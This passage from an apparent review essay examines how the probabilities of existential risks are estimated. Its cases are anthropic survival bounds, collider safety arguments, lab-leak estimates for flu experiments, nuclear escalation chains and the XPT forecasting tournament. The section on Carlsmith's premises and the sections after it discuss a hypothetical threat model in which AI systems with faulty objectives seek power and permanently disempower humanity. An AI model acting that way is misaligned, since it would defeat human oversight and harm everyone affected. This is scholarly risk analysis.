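Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who has never been at risk from eruptions on Earth and who studies the Earth's history. Seeing that life there has survived for a very long time, she would reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth knows the same facts and should reach the same conclusion.

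The eruption example shows the error in the factor of 5.5. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, the probability of a history of 11 periods with exactly one eruption, in a given period, which humanity survives, is (1/2)¹¹ multiplied by the 10 per cent chance of surviving. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, the same history is about 72 times more probable. The 10 per cent cancels out of the comparison, so the history strongly favours 1 in 11, the observed frequency. The calculation that produced the factor of 5.5 accounts for how misleadingly quiet a world with a 50 per cent chance of eruptions would look to its survivors, but leaves out how unlikely that world would be to have any survivors.

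Thomas makes the same criticism of the corrected survival bound, which assumes that humans lived long enough to do science, although their survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original bound again, even if science takes a fixed time to develop. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably acceptable.

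Thomas's argument is persuasive, though he acknowledges that one step is controversial. The step concerns how people should reason about which of many possible observers they are, and philosophers have several competing theories about this. The dispute makes little difference to the survival bound, because the two sides differ by less than a factor of two unless science advances on a nearly fixed timetable. Species whose survival was not necessary for ours also provide evidence. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash after the Toba eruption, which makes it less likely that humans survived it only by extraordinary luck.

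### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Particle colliders drive beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth, and similar worries later arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. People feared that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. They also feared that the collisions might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads outwards at the speed of light.

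Nobody has ever seen any of these events, so there is no frequency to count. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. Hut and Rees used this fact in 1983 to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay, and other physicists later made the same argument about strangelets.

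Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an inexact comparison for colliders, because whatever they create keeps moving fast and may pass straight through. When two beams meet head-on, their products can be left almost at rest, with more time to react with nearby matter. Physicists therefore need further assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they survive being slowed down. A review by Busza and colleagues, commissioned for RHIC, gave three upper bounds on the risk. In the revised version, the bounds for a ten-year run ranged from 1 in 50 billion on the most favourable assumptions to 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious.

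*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) shows how easily people can misread such bounds. The most cautious bound in the first version of the review was about 1 in 10,000, which the review described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent suggests how this mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be *e* to the power of −10,000, practically zero. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at RHIC implies an average of only one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, so the chance of producing none is *e* to the power of −1, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore no real evidence against a risk as high as the stated bound. At the 10 per cent standard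 used for human survival, the bound would be 2.3 times weaker.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a related mistake. They calculated from the observed rate of exploding stars that the risk over RHIC's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million, and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if the risk in each were 1 in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 per cent.

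These calculations also give only upper bounds, not estimates of the risk. Kent stresses that they are all consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current physics implies. He contrasts them with a remark by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, who reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The surviving technical report contains no such probability, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

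Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised a different objection to the cosmic-ray argument. They argued that the Earth's survival shows little about the risk, because observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction. They looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. For black holes and strangelets, the other planets and very old stars provide such evidence, since most of them could have been destroyed without killing anyone on Earth. The risk of vacuum decay is harder to bound because its bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

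Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to bound the risk of vacuum decay. If vacuum-decay bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached that part of the universe. The Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From models of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that such natural catastrophes occur less than once in a billion years, at 99.9 per cent confidence. They then assumed that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, which gave a collider risk below one in a trillion a year.

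Kent (2005) replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this reasoning fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid or a strangelet can only destroy a planet that already exists, so a planet that formed late is as likely to last a given time as one that formed early. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble would also prevent planets from forming in that region later. His other objection, which also applies to vacuum decay, is that on cautious assumptions the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10 between natural and collider risk, instead of 1,000. That would make the final figure one in 10 billion, a hundred times higher.

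If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need their correction either. He applies the ordinary survival calculation to the age of the universe and finds, at 95 per cent confidence, that vacuum decay occurs less than once in 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, with the same model and confidence level, gives a weaker bound of once in 2.5 billion years.

### Comparing an artificial risk with asteroids

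Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a simple rule, which Kent calls the "asteroid test", for deciding whether such risks were acceptable. At the time, scientists put the chance of an impact by a 10 km asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year. Because people might survive such an impact, the natural extinction risk from asteroids was put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The test accepts an artificial risk below about 1 in a billion a year, and a stricter version requires the risk to be far below that.

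Only some of the bounds for RHIC meet the limit. The Dar team's bound, spread over ten years, is 1 in 500 million a year, just above the limit. The most cautious bound in the revised review is 1 in a million a year, a thousand times too high, while the most favourable is well below the limit. Since these are upper bounds, one that exceeds the limit means only that nobody has shown the collider to be safe enough.

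Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the rule reasonable. Its appeal is that a risk that adds a hundredth to an existing danger hardly changes humanity's prospects. But he objects that one danger cannot justify adding another that is easy to avoid. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year by pointing out that natural deaths are far more numerous. Asteroid impacts are also not strictly unavoidable, since people can look for asteroids and might deflect them.

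The test's limit for colliders also depends on which asteroids it counts. If it counted only undiscovered asteroids above 10 km, whose impact risk is below about 1 in 10 billion a year, the limit would be at least ten times stricter, even though nothing about colliders had changed.

Kent prefers to compare expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 1 in 50 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British policy on radioactive waste limited the risk of killing a handful of people to 1 in a million a year. Applying that standard consistently to the whole population would require an extinction risk far below 1 in 1,000 trillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. He calculates that counting future generations as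 well would make the limit another 10 million times lower.

He concedes that this may be too strict, because research might also have a small chance of saving many lives. It would also be hard to know whether to believe a physicist's calculation that the probability was 10⁻¹⁵.

### When a mistake is more likely than the disaster

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The overall probability is

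$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

They imagine that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is still almost exactly one in a billion, but the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

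A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The Dar team's argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance overall. These figures are rough guides, since many errors do not affect a conclusion and physicists may be more careful than average.

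An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

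Ord and colleagues count the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the RHIC safety case as another failure, one that went unnoticed during five years of operation. If Thomas is right, the safety case was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken, but either way, capable people published a faulty argument about the destruction of the Earth.

The weakest part of the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. A flaw in the argument doesn't make the activity dangerous, and there may be nothing to go on except a general sense of how plausible the danger is. Ord and colleagues calculate that, to keep expected deaths from the LHC below 1,000, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 per cent, even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument.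 Someone who trusts the general success of physics could reasonably put the probability much lower, but that figure would be a credence, not a calculated bound.

Giddings and Mangano give three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not be dangerous. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged black holes trapped in planets and stars. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be a danger, though they are not completely independent, since each relies on some of the same physics.

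Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the probability it supports. If the calculated figure is one in a billion, doubt is likely to raise it, because almost any other value is higher, and the increase can be a thousandfold. Doubt can lower a large figure only in proportion to the chance of a mistake. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the reasoning behind a figure of 1 in 10 is worthless, the overall probability is still at least 1 in 20.

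This matters when comparing risks such as asteroids and AI, which Ord's table lists at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10, a difference of a factor of 100,000. The next table applies the same illustrative doubts to both figures.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Probability of catastrophe if it is | 1 in 1,000,000 becomes | 1 in 10 becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
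| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 10 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10 | 980 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The order of the risks never changes, but the ratio between them falls from 100,000 to 10. A claim that one risk is 100,000 times as large as another depends heavily on the smaller figure, even if the larger one is far more controversial.

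The survival record limits how far a mistake by astronomers could raise the estimated extinction risk from asteroids. Humanity has lived with impacts for 200,000 years, so the risk is unlikely to exceed 1 in 870 a century. If we use that as the probability of extinction when the astronomers' argument is unsound, a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake raises the asteroid figure to about 1 in 80,000, instead of 1 in 9,900. With the bound from the genus *Homo*, it rises only to about 1 in 470,000. Newer dangers have a much shorter record. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and at the same 10 per cent standard this rules out only an average extinction risk above about 1 in 35 a year.

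## Laboratory pandemics, nuclear war and AI: probabilities built from chains of assumptions

No engineered pandemic, full-scale nuclear war or AI takeover is known to have happened, so researchers often estimate the probability of one by multiplying along a chain of steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

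The formula is exact, but errors in its inputs multiply too. If three steps each have a true probability of 1 in 5 and someone puts each at 1 in 10, the answer is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 125. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When six estimates are each wrong by a factor of 2, in directions decided by coin tosses, the product is most often wrong by a factor of 4. When all six are wrong in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 64. That can easily happen, because one person usually makes all the estimates, and someone who trusts the safeguards at the first step will probably trust them at the later ones.

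### The dispute over influenza experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed around 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passes from one person to another. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam published an experiment that produced a version able to spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The team wanted to learn which mutations might allow the virus to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, and in 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work.

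Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus. American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. The second is the probability that the infection spreads around the world, which ranges from 5 to 60 per cent in simple models. The product is a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

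Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same infection reports and the same two steps. He concluded that in his own laboratory, which ten people have access to, an infection that spread to others would occur less than once in 33 billion years. His range works out to an annual probability of 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion, about 40 million times lower than the critics' range.

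The table splits this factor of 40 million into the choices that produce it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's original calculation includes none of these reductions. The objections come from their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Choice | Lowers Fouchier's estimate by a factor of | His reason | The objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four reported infections involved a virus | There is no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents, and the 2,044 years include bacterial work |
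| Counting people instead of laboratories | 3.4 | Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 in the American data | People with access may spend little time in the laboratory |
| Extra containment | 10 | Airtight cabinets, and experienced staff who handle animals in pairs | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinating staff | 2.9 | Influenza vaccine is about 65% effective | The reported infection rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
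| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The drugs are about 80% effective | The rate already reflects prompt treatment too, and an altered virus may resist the drugs |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | They are vaccinated and treated | The reduction is probably closer to 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | A worker meets one person at most, instead of about 100 | There are no data for this figure, and quarantine requires someone to notice the infection |
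| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | It should spread less well between humans | The purpose of the experiments was to learn about spread between humans |

The first five rows reduce the chance of an infection from 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 1,000,000. The last three reduce the chance of onward spread by a factor of 20,000, so more of the disagreement is about the second step than the first. Clinical studies support the figures for vaccine and drug effectiveness, the best-measured factors, but together these account for a factor of only 14. The round numbers 10, 100 and 100 together account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledges that the true size of the factor of 10 is unknown and that he assumed it.

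He also treats the infection reports, which record no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, as showing a rate below 1 in 2,044, but a somewhat higher rate could easily produce no infections in that time. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 3 divided by the number of years, which here is 0.15 per cent a year, hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent they started with. Even this limit is too low, because many of those years belong to laboratories that did no high-containment work with viruses.

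The reductions for treatment and quarantine also depend on each other, because both require someone to notice the exposure or infection. In a simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, the chance that an infection goes undetected is roughly 5 to 15 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, treatment and quarantine together cannot cut the average chance of onward spread by more than a factor of 10, however well they work in the other 90 per cent of cases. Replacing the two factors of 100 with a single factor of 10 makes the final estimate a thousand times higher, or somewhat less if vaccination also reduces spread from the undetected cases.

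The second step is also conditional on the first, so anyone estimating its probability has to assume that someone has caught the virus despite the vaccine and the drugs. One possible explanation is that the vaccine and drugs do not work against this strain, in which case they would not do much to stop that person from infecting others either. Another is that the person was infected at a second laboratory that had been sent the virus, where the first laboratory's airtight cabinets and staff vaccinations offered no protection. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out samples of anthrax, Ebola and influenza that were more dangerous than they believed.

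Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is probably too high for Erasmus MC, as it does not account for precautions that go well beyond the normal standard. They accept that it should be adjusted for such precautions and leave the size of the adjustment to impartial assessors. Fouchier also notes that nobody recorded a laboratory infection in a decade of influenza transmission studies. If we grant him the full factor of 10 for containment and another 10 for treatment and quarantine, the probability is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. Klotz (2015) arrived at about 1 in 33,000 in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, by multiplying a 0.03 per cent chance that an infection reaches the community by a 10 per cent chance that it then causes a pandemic. Fouchier (2015) answered that institutional and government inspectors had audited his laboratory's procedures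 and found them appropriate.

Someone who cannot decide between the two sides should end up much closer to the higher estimate. If a reader is 90 per cent confident in Fouchier's calculation and 10 per cent confident in Lipsitch and Inglesby's, the overall probability is a tenth of the higher estimate, which is still about 4 million times Fouchier's. Doubt about a safety argument for a particle collider has the same effect.

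The gap also depends on the unit. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a second calculation from three infections in 634,500 hours of work at a US government institute, a rate of about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. This gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year, and Fouchier's figure per person is 2 billion times lower. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), complains that inconsistent units make the assessments nearly impossible to compare. He adds that the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. Fouchier dismisses the American incidents because they involved other pathogens, other kinds of laboratory or no infection, while his critics see them as failures of the procedures on which his estimate relies. Rozell doubts that any single assessment will settle the dispute, and recommends designing experiments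 that use less dangerous viruses.

Comparing either figure with those in Ord's table requires assuming how many laboratories will do such work and for how long. If ten laboratories did it for a century, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply a 10 to 63 per cent chance of at least one pandemic, while Fouchier's would imply a chance of between 1 in 400 million and 1 in 33 million.

These are probabilities of a pandemic, and extinction would be far less likely. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 24 to 38 per cent of the world would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Erratum* (2015) corrects the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. Even 1.6 billion deaths would leave more than three-quarters of humanity alive. Fouchier thinks such death rates are unrealistic, partly because no ferret died after catching the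 virus through the air. But only six ferrets caught it that way, and his critics calculate that zero deaths among six is compatible with a death rate of up to 46 per cent.

### Nuclear war from a Cuban-type crisis

In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman built a similar chain for a nuclear war that grows out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It has four steps: an event that could set off such a crisis, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible triggering events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year, one of which led to a crisis. He gave each of the last two steps a probability of 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, or 2 to 39 per cent over a century.

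The top of his range is 25 times the bottom. All of that spread comes from the last two steps, because he treated the first two as exact, although they rest on very small counts. Three events in 50 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 18 per cent a year, and the count of three depends on a judgement about which events could have led to a crisis. The evidence on the third step is a single crisis that ended peacefully, and it would have ended that way half the time even if the chance of nuclear use had been 50 per cent. There are no cases for the fourth step, because nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power.

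Beard and colleagues criticise Hellman for openly selecting his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". This caution is reasonable when estimating a lower bound, but it makes his result harder to compare with best estimates. His chain also leaves out other routes to nuclear war, such as a false alarm outside a crisis. With those included, the total would be higher than his estimate, unless his guesses for the last two steps are too high.

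Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war refers to existential catastrophe, which would require another step. Ord's figure implies that about 1 in 20 full-scale wars would permanently ruin humanity's prospects at the low end of Hellman's range, and about 1 in 400 at the high end.

### Carlsmith's six premises about AI

The best-known chain for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021). Carlsmith considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with faulty objectives take power from humans by 2070 because power is useful for almost any objective. He divides this scenario into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

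| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would serve those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
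| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Halving all six probabilities would divide the result by 64, to 0.08 per cent. Lowering every value by 10 percentage points would give 1.6 per cent, and raising every value by 10 points (with the last capped at 100 per cent) would give 13 per cent. The higher result is about eight times the lower, yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise of this kind deserves 40 per cent or 50.

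In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The people Open Philanthropy invited to review his report gave overall estimates ranging from less than one in a million to more than three in four.

Carlsmith calls his figure "highly-unstable" and warns that the probabilities are subjective, that the premises are imprecisely worded and that an argument with many steps can mislead. A long chain can make a risk look too small, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 98 per cent, the product is 89 per cent, but a cautious person who gives each step 80 per cent will get 26 per cent. Using fewer steps doesn't remove the problem. Ord's estimate for AI has two steps, so halving both would only divide it by 4, but his single figure of 20 per cent for losing control combines most of the steps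 that Carlsmith tries to estimate separately.

The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, as Carlsmith says. If one premise is false, that rules out this route but not the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list harmful use by people, failures within organisations, competition to deploy unsafe systems, and AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives. They also describe a gradual loss of human influence with no sudden disaster. Each route needs its own sequence of steps with its own evidence, and they reject a single formula for all of them.

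Adding routes can raise the total probability considerably. With four independent routes at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19 per cent. Real routes would be correlated, since weak oversight makes several of them more likely at once. This would lower the total, though not below the probability of the most likely route. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities.

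### Averaging over uncertain steps

Alex Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that giving each step a single value hides people's uncertainty and leads many of them to overestimate the risk. He surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and asked them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Their average answers were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 per cent, which multiply to 18.7 per cent.

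Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher. The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, if four answers are 60 per cent and a fifth is 10 per cent, the product is about 1.3 per cent even when the sixth is 100 per cent.

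So far the argument is sound, provided that a catastrophe requires every step. It is useful for choosing what to study, because it shows which step best separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Bates concludes that this step is whether a misbehaving system could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. The 14 self-described experts put the probability of that at 76 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent for the whole group. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and the whole group's.

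His headline figure of 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean of the simulated odds, is harder to defend. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn contains 1 red ball in 100 or 49 in 100. The chance of drawing a red ball is 25 per cent, the ordinary average of 1 and 49 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 per cent, and anyone who accepted bets on red at those odds would lose money on average. If the simulated results represent worlds we might be living in, the ordinary average is the right probability to act on. Bates reports that it stays close to the 15 per cent suggested by the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose essay competition he was entering.

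Uncertainty about the steps does not by itself lower this average, because when the draws for different steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. When the same people tend to give high answers throughout, the average of their totals is higher than that product. Suppose half of a group puts each of two steps at 90 per cent and the other half puts each at 10 per cent. The average answer for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives 25 per cent. But the individual totals are 81 per cent and 1 per cent, which average 41 per cent. Mixing answers from different people removes this pattern. The pattern may be one reason why Bates's respondents gave an average of 23 per cent when he asked them for the total directly.

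The geometric mean of odds can be defended as a way to combine forecasts from equally good forecasters, and Bates's data come from a survey. But that defence would need evidence that the method pools opinions well on questions like this one. Bates cares more about the spread of the results than about any single figure, and he acknowledges that the ordinary average and the median are both higher than 1.6 per cent.

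### What recent developments bear on

Recent developments in AI bear mainly on Carlsmith's first two premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for when AI will perform every economically valuable task better than humans. All of these dates fall well before 2070, even though this standard is more demanding than the first premise's. As for incentives, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent advances have drawn hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

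Raising the probability of the first premise to 100 per cent would bring Carlsmith's 2021 figure to 7.9 per cent, and raising the second as well would bring it to only 9.9 per cent. If he reached his later figure of more than 10 per cent through the same chain, he must also have raised at least one of the other four.

Those four are much harder to settle. Experiments on current systems and failures of systems in use are incomplete evidence about the third and fourth premises, because a method that controls today's systems may not control more capable ones, and a failure that people quickly correct does far less than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth premise is about whether people could still correct the problem once it had become that serious. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand over decisions to AI because those that do will outperform those that don't. They think the handover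 would be irreversible because AI abilities would grow so much faster than human ones. If they are right, the fifth premise should have a probability well above 40 per cent, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the systems' goals are compatible with human welfare. Their case is theoretical, though, and someone who expects governments to intervene could reasonably keep the lower value.

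Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the relevant disasters. A chain can only include steps that somebody has thought of. They propose repeated rounds in which one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance specialists independently estimate the probability and cost of each. This should leave fewer disasters unconsidered, but the probabilities would still be judgements about events that have never happened.

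### Steps with and without data

Carpenter and colleagues point out that researchers who suspect a drug harms the liver already know what liver damage looks like and can count the patients who suffer it. Astronomers are in a similar position with impacts. The process that produces near-Earth objects and craters is ongoing, so they can use each new survey to check whether an earlier estimate of the rate was too high or too low.

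Some steps in the chains for human-made risks also have such a process behind them. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, the roughly 290 laboratories in the American data would report about six high-containment infections in a decade, so a few decades of honest reporting could show whether the rate was badly wrong. This method can't practically test Fouchier's rate of 1 in 10 million per person per year, because with 10,000 people at work, it would take about 3,000 years without an infection to establish a rate that low.

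Records of laboratory infections provide little evidence about how often an infected worker would start a pandemic, because the only direct evidence would be a pandemic that began that way. The last steps in Hellman's and Carlsmith's chains have the same problem. Another fifty years of crises without nuclear use would be evidence that crises seldom lead to it, but the chance of escalation after the first weapon is used would remain as uncertain as it is now. Any number of AI failures that people manage to correct would provide only indirect evidence about a system that could prevent them from correcting it.

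## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Hellman and Carlsmith filled the gaps in their chains with their own judgement. Researchers can also put the same question to many people and see how far the answers agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022.

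### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The institute looked for experts through advertisements, organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories. Williams, who wrote up the results on disease with the institute, warns that the 14 experts on biological risk, eight of whom were graduate students, do not represent their field.

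Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out two differences between the experts and the superforecasters, both taken from the full report. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51 per cent, compared with 19 per cent), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

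Participants worked through four stages, at first alone and later in teams. Each team wrote the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They feared that written discussion of deadly diseases might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction from disease only in separate surveys before and after the tournament.

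Some participants won prizes for good written arguments, but rewarding accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for this subject because feedback comes slowly. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores.

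Scoring forecasters on how well they predict a careful group's answer can encourage careful thought, since one way to predict that answer is to work through the question as the group would. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so if everyone in the group makes the same mistake, the forecaster who expects that mistake gets the best score.

### What the forecasters predicted

The table shows the median probabilities of extinction by 2100. The figures for AI and natural causes come from Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The figures for nuclear weapons come from a similar summary by the institute. The expert column gives AI experts' estimates for AI, nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risk experts' estimates for disease. The last row covers experts of every kind.

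| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 13 |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 0.012% | 1.01% | 7 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% | – | – |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |

The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from each separate cause add up to about 0.5 per cent, half their median for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate answers need not add up to the median for the total, and some participants may have had dangers other than the listed causes in mind when they estimated the total.

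AI comes first in both columns, but the next two places differ. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons is six times their figure for disease, while the experts' figure for disease is almost twice their figure for nuclear weapons. (Williams writes that every group, including the specialists, thought disease the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which these medians contradict.)

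Different experts answered for each cause, so the expert column also doesn't show how any one group ranked the causes. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. If the seven disease experts were generally more pessimistic than the nuclear experts, disease could have the higher estimate even if everyone in both groups thought nuclear weapons were more dangerous. The superforecasters answered for all the causes, so their estimates are better for comparing them.

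Even their order depends on the outcome and the date.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
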